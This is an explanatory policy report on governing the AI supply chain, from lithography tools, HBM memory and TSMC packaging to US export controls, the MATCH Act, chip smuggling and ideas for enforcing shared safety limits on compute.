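# Governing AI supply chains: which countries and firms could be bound by shared safety limits

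## The AI supply chain and what a shared safety limit would ask of it

The AI supply chain is the sequence of suppliers whose products and services are used to build and distribute advanced AI models, from the machines that print circuits on silicon to the websites where people download finished models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not build a model without chips, memory, buildings, electricity and data, which mostly come from other suppliers. At several links in the chain, only a handful of firms can supply what everyone further along needs.

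A state that wants AI developers to follow a rule can impose it on them directly or work through their suppliers. A link in the supply chain offers leverage when a few actors can monitor, set conditions on or refuse access to something others need. So far governments have used this leverage mainly against rivals. The United States, for example, restricts chip sales to China to keep its own lead. A shared safety limit, by contrast, is a rule on AI development, deployment or security that several states or firms accept together, and it applies to all of them, including the country with the most chips.

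Analysts do not agree on where the chain begins and ends. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* covers chips, data centres and networks and leaves out data, algorithms and models. Brookings (2026) includes minerals, energy, data and models as separate layers. In *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council issue brief, Brackett (2026) recommends that the US government settle on a definition, since a very broad one makes it hard to set priorities and a narrow one hides risks. The wider definition is more useful for safety because some of the rules that states might want concern data or published models, over which hardware suppliers have little influence.

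### The chain, link by link

Production starts with chipmaking tools. Lithography machines use light to draw circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, sells EUV machines. Its two main competitors in lithography, Nikon and Canon, have no working equivalent, according to the OECD. The tools that deposit and etch thin layers of material come largely from American and Japanese firms.

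Chip factories buy these tools and make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all AI processors. A processor also needs fast memory beside it, and three firms make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at scale. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. *AI Chip Components*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks processor wafers, packaging and memory as separate inputs. The finished AI chip carries the name of its designer, usually Nvidia, which owns no factory. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. Chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*.

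Server makers then build the chips into servers, and data-centre operators install the servers by the thousand with power, cooling and fast networks. Many developers rent this capacity. OpenAI gets most of its computing power, or compute, from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google.

Training data enters at this point: text, images and code from the web, licensed archives, and examples that paid workers write or grade. Training turns data and compute into a set of numbers, the model's weights. The developer can keep the weights on controlled servers and sell access over the internet, often through the large cloud providers, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can download and run. Hugging Face is the best-known platform for such downloads, and Brackett reports that Chinese providers' models overtook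 American ones there in 2025.

| Link | Main firms | Main states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tools | ASML, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan |
| Chip factories | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States, China |
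| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent | United States, China |
| Training data | Many publishers, websites and labelling firms | Widely spread |
| Trained models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba | United States, China |
| Hosting and distribution | The large clouds, Hugging Face | United States, China |

### What makes a link governable

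Some links in the supply chain are easier to govern than others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for comparing them, and it names four properties.

- **Detectability**: outsiders can notice the activity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building around it needs permits and a grid connection.
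- **Excludability**: whoever holds the input can keep others from using it. The owner of a chip can, at the crudest, unplug it.
- **Quantifiability**: an inspector can measure how much of it there is. Chips have published specifications and anyone with access can count them.
- **Concentration**: few suppliers exist, so a regulator has few firms to deal with.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration. They rate training data low on detectability and concentration and medium on the other two. They rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability. Trained models rate high only on concentration, presumably because so few firms can train a frontier model.

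The gap exists because chips are physical objects, while weights and datasets are information. While one customer uses a chip, nobody else can use the same computing power, but many people can use copies of the same weights or dataset at once. A developer can guard these on its own servers, but once they are published or stolen, copying them costs almost nothing and nobody can recall the copies. The paper's example is RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. The ratings are the judgement of the paper's contributors, not measurements, and the high marks for compute have exceptions. Some data centres could be built underground or inside other industrial sites, and developers may learn to spread training over many smaller ones.

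Besides the four factors, it matters how quickly a customer could find or build another source after a refusal. Replacing chip tools would take many years, as EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Huawei's output gives some idea of how hard it is to replace finished chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its share could drop to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. At the other end of the chain, a developer turned away by one platform can upload the same weights elsewhere within hours. Each refusal also weakens a supplier's leverage, because it gives customers a reason to pay for an alternative. A safety limit that China helped write would presumably create less of that pressure than a ban aimed at China, though it would not remove it.

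### How to count compute

Most proposals for limits use units of compute because it is the most measurable input. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and operations per second measure the speed of a chip. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Its peak speed is roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half that on 16-bit numbers.

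US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Using its 16-bit speed gives the same result. Stocks of different chips can be added up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power.

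How well a chip runs models for users depends on its memory and its links to other chips, as well as its peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A limit written in H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

### The main kinds of safety limit

A **compute threshold** attaches duties to any training run above a set size. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then test and secure it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* places GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2023 and early 2024, at around that level. Rules based on compute can also serve rivalry between countries. The American rule that CSIS was analysing, which the US government has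 since rescinded, sorted countries into tiers and shut China out, whatever precautions a Chinese developer might take.

A **capability threshold** depends on what a model can do. For example, the duty might begin when tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. This kind of threshold is closer to the harm people worry about, but someone has to test the model to apply it.

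**Security rules** protect weights and chips from theft or tampering. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed baseline security requirements for export packages that give foreign countries direct access to large amounts of advanced compute. **Use prohibitions** ban particular applications, as the AI Act does with certain kinds of social scoring. **Incident reporting rules** require firms to tell an authority, and perhaps other governments, about events such as the theft of weights or a serious accident involving a model.

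### What a supplier can observe

Most of these limits concern models, which most suppliers never see. ASML knows which factories bought its machines, and TSMC knows which designer ordered a batch of wafers. A chip designer may not know who will run its chips, because it often delivers them to a server maker, as Epoch AI points out. A cloud provider knows more, because it can see chip-hours, power draw, network traffic and the name on the account. But even a regulator who has found a data centre does not know which models run inside it, as Sastry and colleagues note. The owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems, and would have to distinguish AI work from other work on the site.

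Before a supplier can enforce a safety limit, someone has to restate it in terms of what the supplier can observe.

Compute thresholds are the easiest safety limits to translate into something a supplier can measure. An H100 working at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes around 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month. A cloud provider that bills by the chip-hour can notice such an order, but the customer could split it among three providers, none of which would see the whole. A large order may also be for running finished models rather than training new ones. Sastry and colleagues cite older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that running finished models makes up 80 to 90% of the AI workload.

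Any fixed numerical limit also becomes outdated as computing capacity grows. At the same 40% utilization, a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about half an hour. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. More recent data from Epoch AI show somewhat slower growth in new supply, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

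Capability thresholds can't be converted this way. According to Institute for Progress figures reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article by the Russian trade outlet ServerNews, the United States has roughly 16 times China's compute for training AI, yet leading Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. The institute attributes part of the catching up to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Specialised models can also be dangerous even when trained with little compute. It seems more realistic to use compute as a trigger, so that above a certain number of chip-hours the provider asks for proof that an approved evaluator has tested the model. The provider then only has to check a document, because the evaluator has already judged the capability.

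Security rules are easier, at least for data centres, where the operator controls the doors and the access logs. A chip maker has almost no way to enforce rules on prohibited uses. A company that hosts a model may be able to examine requests to it, but a platform that distributes open weights can't see how they are used after download. Suppliers can report incidents that happen to them, such as a missing shipment or a break-in, but would usually depend on the developer for information about other incidents.

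### Where the compute is and who owns it

How far such rules would reach depends on where the chips are and who owns them. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate draws on customs records, which are informative because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), gives an American share of 78% for the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of chips by number, but many were weaker models.

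Other countries host much less. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI cluster in operation. An Oxford census of nine cloud companies, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries, with only 26 in the United States and 22 in China. These counts make compute look more evenly spread than it is, because one region can hold many times the compute of another.

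Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By its estimate, Google alone owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%.

The American share by location and the hyperscalers' share by ownership are close only by coincidence. A Google chip in Finland counts toward the hyperscalers' share but not the American one, while a CoreWeave chip in Texas counts only toward the American share. China's two figures differ partly because they cover different periods, and probably also because the ownership estimate omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the compute there.

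Neither count shows who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad, a practice known as remote access, which is the subject of a US rule of November 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude these rented chips because they cover only hardware that physically entered China. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress estimates this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and expects it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

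Governments also have legal claims based on location and ownership, since a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and, to some extent, over its own companies when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and reports that the 18% with American operators accounted for 48% of the total investment. The sample ends in 2024, includes projects that were only planned, and names no operator for 36% of the value, so the true share could be quite different. Even so, the United States could probably regulate a good part of the compute abroad through its own companies, although host countries would also have a claim to jurisdiction over the same data centres. Export controls do not cover the chips already inside the United States, which make up nearly three-quarters of what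 a safety limit would have to cover.

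## Chipmaking tools, chip factories and memory

Chips already in data centres are hard to bring under a new rule, but every new chip comes from one of a few factories. If the world's total compute keeps growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, roughly 70% of what will be running a year from now does not exist yet.

### How an AI chip is made

The hardest chipmaking machine to copy is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. A laser inside it hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the heated tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Mirrors direct this light onto a mask with the circuit pattern, then onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML assembles the machines in the Netherlands. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German firms, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego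 develops the light source. Germany and the United States could therefore each disrupt production of EUV machines, although neither could build one alone.

Between exposures, other machines lay down thin films, etch the pattern into them, and clean and measure the wafer. The largest makers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

TSMC uses all this equipment to make the processor. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation, or node, with a size in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser circuits. The leading AI chips use nodes of 3 to 5 nanometres, and Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's capacity at such advanced nodes at about 90%. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts Taiwan's share of the entire contract chipmaking market at more than 78%.

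The memory comes from separate factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026* describes SK Hynix as dominant and Samsung as closing the gap with its newest generation. Micron estimates that the HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. All three firms have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

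TSMC then sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon whose wiring connects them. Its capacity for this advanced packaging rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later.

Epoch AI estimates that the factory makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If a company refused to supply memory or packaging, deliveries could fall within about two months, depending on how much the customer had in stock. Refusing to sell chipmaking tools takes years to have its full effect, because a factory can keep using the machines it has.

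### Where AI is the main customer

The links also differ in how many other customers a refusal to supply would affect. Epoch AI estimated how much of each component Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025 by multiplying their estimated chip sales by what each chip contains. The four American designers took over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of the advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers went into products such as phones, PCs and networking equipment. The packaging figure is somewhat uncertain, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts it at 80 to 85% after TSMC expanded.

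A safety condition on sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or chip packaging would affect the AI industry almost exclusively, while one on advanced wafers would mostly burden firms that have nothing to do with AI. This puts South Korea in an unusual position, because it hosts very little AI compute but two of the three HBM makers are Korean.

Suppliers have more influence when their component is scarce, and the scarcest component has changed over time. It was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Memory's share of component costs rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. Processor wafers were easier to get because AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for them, but they may become scarcer as Nvidia moves its next chips to the 3-nanometre node. An agreement that relied on only one of these components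 could become much weaker within a few years.

### How American rules reach factories abroad

American factories made 37% of the world's chips in 1990 and 12% in 2021, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). But the United States still has its toolmakers, and it uses their position to regulate factories in other countries.

The foreign direct product rule is a group of rules that extend American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company orders a powerful AI chip from TSMC in Taiwan. The order falls under the rule if an important machine in the factory is a product of American technology, and one almost certainly is. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, presumes in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that any integrated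 circuit has passed through at least one American tool. Because of the chip's performance and its Chinese buyer, TSMC needs a licence from Washington even though the chip never enters the United States. TSMC can hardly refuse to comply, because its factories need American tools, parts and software.

The 2024 rule also put HBM under export controls and extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made chipmaking tools, including some that merely contain a chip made with American equipment. The bureau wants to slow China's military modernisation, and it also warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The licence requirement, however, depends on the destination and the buyer, so an American developer could train a dangerous model on the same chips without a licence.

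The rule is hard to apply because a foundry (a factory that makes other firms' designs) may not know what it is making. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) listed several reasons. Customers can misstate a chip's performance. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and even with the file, performance is hard to judge. A customer can also order a modest processor and have another company package it into something more powerful. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of chips that had high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors, but the bureau found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits.

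In January 2025 the bureau therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that an advanced processor, broadly one made at the 16/14-nanometre node or finer, is a controlled AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The bureau chose the node because the foundry can verify it immediately, and the transistor count because the packager can confirm it. Suppliers cannot check a chip's eventual use.

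There were three main ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on the bureau's list of **approved designers**, which it has vetted.
- The designer counts as an **authorised designer**. It has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information about the order, which the foundry passes to the bureau.
- A trusted packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

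The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows these routes. Designers from China and other countries that already faced licence requirements for AI chips can no longer rely on a packager's confirmation. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the rule also narrows the options for designers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If a chip is in fact controlled and its designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

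TSMC reacted within days. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), it will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence, which leaves most Chinese designers with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. It also reportedly held shipments to designers outside China while it checked their paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* notes that phones, televisions and cars contain chips made at the restricted nodes. The node is therefore a poor guide to whether a chip is meant for AI, although a foundry can verify it easily.

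The approved list could support a shared safety limit if, for instance, staying on it required designers to report their large customers. The route open to a designer now depends largely on its nationality and ownership.

### Dutch and Japanese tool controls

The United States cannot control every chip tool by itself, and existing multilateral rules do not fill the gap. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on military and dual-use goods, covers only a narrow set of chip tools, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). Countries have aligned their controls mainly as a result of direct pressure and negotiation.

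The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. After the United States introduced broad controls in October 2022, it pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to follow, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking tools that July, and the Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. DUV machines use a longer wavelength than EUV but can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times. The United States then claimed control over some older DUV models, and the Dutch government took over their licensing in 2024.

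Japan and the Netherlands gained a concession by cooperating. The American rule of December 2024 largely exempts toolmakers in listed countries that can impose their own controls on the tools. Both countries are on the list, but South Korea is not. An ally that adopts its own controls can therefore keep making its own licensing decisions.

The three countries still differ over parts and maintenance. Since 2022, the United States has restricted what Americans may do to support advanced Chinese factories, while ASML still services machines there. Kevin Kurland, a former US Commerce Department official, points out in Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* that listed Chinese toolmakers cannot buy American parts but can replace many of them with European and Japanese ones. Toolmakers in all three countries still earn a great deal from China. It accounted for 29.1% of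 ASML's revenue in 2025 and more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion there.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would use compulsion to close most of these gaps. The Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt comparable restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If they did not, and further delay would harm US national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict their toolmakers itself. The bill covers a wider range of DUV machines. It would also require licences for repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories, and the department would normally refuse these licences.

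As of 4 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Dutch foreign minister said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was working to stop the chip bill. The Dutch objections concern money and sovereignty, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government accepts export licensing but wants to decide cases individually and without an American deadline. That leaves more room for a safety rule the Netherlands had helped write than the dispute over the MATCH Act might suggest.

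Maintenance may be the strongest part of the bill. IO+ reports that Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers. A supplier can set conditions only once when it sells a machine but many times under a service contract, so a state that wanted continuing compliance with a safety limit might get more from controlling maintenance than from controlling sales of new machines. However, customers who were cut off might find someone else to do the work. A lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* thinks the machines would probably pass to a Chinese company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them.

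### Counting chips from memory

Because there are so few suppliers, they could help count AI chips as well as refuse sales. Nearly every leading AI chip contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is used mainly in AI chips, and only three firms outside China make it at scale. If those firms reported their deliveries, an inspector could estimate how many AI chips should exist and compare that estimate with the number chip designers declared.

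The calculation depends on the number of memory stacks in each chip. Nvidia's B300 has eight stacks of 36 gigabytes each, for a total of 288 gigabytes. In this example every chip is a B300, and the delivery figures are invented.

| Step | Quantity |
|---|---|
| HBM stacks delivered in twelve months | 40.0 million |
| Less stacks that buyers added to their stores | 2.0 million |
| Less 5% of the remainder, lost in packaging | 1.9 million |
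| Stacks in working chips | 36.1 million |
| Expected chips, at eight stacks each | 4.5 million |
| Chips that designers declared | 4.0 million |
| Chips unaccounted for | 0.5 million |

Half a million missing chips would be a serious discrepancy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or nearly 4 H100s per chip. At that rate, the missing chips would have the computing power of about 2 million H100s.

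The gap would not prove that anyone had cheated, because it would disappear if packaging had ruined 16% of the stacks rather than 5%. Inspectors would therefore also need TSMC's packaging records. They would have to allow for designs with more or less memory, and for the delay of at least eight weeks between memory going into a chip and the chip shipping. Counting the processors and packaging capacity used in the same period would help, because an undeclared chip needs those as well.

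Something close to this has already worked with public data. Epoch AI compared the world's HBM supply with its estimate of how much the four American designers had used, and found that about 38% of supply in the last quarter of 2024 was unaccounted for. That fits reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling before new export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December. Epoch AI inferred its quantities from company revenues and analysts' figures, and it warns that the unexplained share includes both errors in its model and purchases by ordinary buyers it does not track. An inspector with the memory makers' sales records could produce a much more accurate estimate and see who had bought the missing stacks.

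The method has two large gaps. It would miss HBM from Chinese makers unless China joined the agreement, and it cannot count AI chips that use other types of memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses a slower, more common type, and Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of these chips in 2026, about half its expected output. A later section discusses treaty proposals to monitor chip factories directly, which would cover some of what a memory count misses.

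### Whether controls speed up substitution

ASML's finance chief has argued that tighter controls would push China to develop competing tools sooner. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but others make it too, and there is evidence for it. Bernstein, a broker cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that Chinese toolmakers will make more than 25% of chip-tool sales in their home market in 2026, up from less than 10% five years earlier. The research firm TrendForce, cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, expects Chinese chip suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, as the foreign share falls from 34% to 21% in a year. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*.

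However, market share can rise just because foreign chips have gone, so it is a poor guide to how much compute China gets. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output. But the chips are weak. Together they are worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia's, which is why Huawei's projected share is under 4%. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei reaches only 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, gives Huawei 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, under production assumptions it calls very aggressive.

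Much of Huawei's output also relied on foreign parts rather than domestic substitutes. A teardown of its best 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese firms had stored more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's Ascend chips will contain Chinese-made HBM. The stockpile also shows that announcing controls in advance gives buyers time to stock up. Something similar happened with lithography machines, as China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024.

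Chinese memory is improving quickly. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had capacity for about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 by 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, if Huawei has only Chinese supplies, and 11 times as much by 2028. Huawei's share of total output is still projected to be only about 1% in 2028, because Nvidia's chips will do far more computing with each gigabyte. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

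China is catching up more slowly in lithography than in memory. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's processors on DUV machines, and industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. Epoch AI does not expect working Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. Foreign memory makers could therefore lose much of their leverage over China within this decade, while ASML will probably keep its leverage for longer.

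It is hard to say how much of China's progress the controls have caused. Beijing wanted a self-sufficient chip industry long before 2022, and in 2026 it capped purchases of an Nvidia chip that Washington was willing to let China buy. The controls have probably sped up an effort that would have gone ahead anyway.

For a safety limit, Huawei's total output also matters more than its size relative to Nvidia's. At 40% of their peak speed, 880,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, in about eight hours. In practice they would be slower. DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. But a small part of that stock would still be enough to reach the threshold in weeks. Holding Huawei to 4% of Nvidia's output may preserve an American lead, but it does not keep Chinese developers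 below such a threshold. Doing so would require their agreement or much tighter restrictions than anyone has achieved so far.

### China's leverage in rare earths

China is a supplier state too. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed in chipmaking tools for uses such as strong magnets and protective coatings. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. On 9 October 2025 it announced much wider controls, which resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value, or if the goods were made with Chinese rare-earth technology. Officials were to review licence applications case by case if the goods would be used to make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, or the tools for such chips.

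The part about foreign-made goods never took effect. Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan at the end of that month, and China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 but kept the April ones. In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The two presidents have since agreed to extend the truce to January 2027, so the October controls will presumably stay suspended until then.

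The MATCH Act could end that arrangement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told The Korea Times that Beijing would see any new American controls as a breach of the Busan agreement and respond with wider controls on rare earths and the equipment for producing them. The Act could also harm safety talks. Former US officials say that Chinese negotiators in Geneva in May 2024 tied progress on AI safety to the removal of American chip controls. The subject did not come up when the two countries discussed AI risks in New York in 2026, but at that point Congress had not yet agreed to put the MATCH Act in the final defence bill.

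## Finished AI chips and the control of who receives them

Controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit the AI chips that China can make, and other American rules limit the finished chips it can buy. The rules on finished chips apply each time a chip changes owner.

### From designer to buyer

In late 2025 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte delivered a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. By November 2026 the rack was in a data centre in Shanghai, where US rules do not allow it. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) gives Gigabyte's account.

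Nvidia designed the chips, TSMC made them, and Gigabyte built them into a rack. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington regulate every later sale, even one between two Asian companies. A seller may need a licence when chips leave the United States, move between two foreign countries, or pass to a new user within a country. Whoever makes the transfer must obtain any licence it requires. In 2025 Gigabyte needed no American licence to supply a Malaysian company, unless that company had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The onward shipment to Shanghai did need a licence, but Gigabyte no longer owned the rack by then.

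Gigabyte says it obtained all the permits it needed and signed agreements barring resale to restricted destinations. After the rack came to light, the company traced it to the Malaysian buyer by serial number, but its records had not shown that the rack had moved.

Server makers can themselves weaken control over who receives AI chips. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation republished in The Indian Express, followed the sales of Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The United States blacklisted Inspur in March 2023, but from April 2024 to February 2026 Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The buyers included data centres that serve Alibaba and ByteDance. Nvidia says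 it sells to well-known partners who work with it to follow the export rules.

A licence can name the end user, restrict the end use, cap the number of chips and require reports. It can also tie the chips to a place, because moving them to a new user or country may require fresh permission. The hardest condition to apply is whom a chip is for. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau of Industry and Security interprets this broadly, treating a chip as "for" a Chinese company if that company bought it through someone else or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's compute. The bureau says this was always the law and that companies in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deals contestable.

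### The licence map since November 2026

The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered China. A year later the United States extended them to the Middle East and to Chinese-owned companies abroad. It then planned a worldwide licence requirement but never enforced it, so companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

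The rule of 19 November added five countries to the roughly 40 that already needed a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Legal 500 describe the result.

| Destination or buyer | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and their companies anywhere | Licence needed and normally refused; case-by-case review for certain weaker chips going to China and Macau |
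| Other countries on the older list | Licence needed and normally granted |
| United Arab Emirates | Licence needed and normally granted; none needed for deals among pre-approved companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence needed, except for users with a US headquarters or US parent |
| All other countries | No licence needed on grounds of destination |

A separate part of the rule, which the next section covers, applies to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

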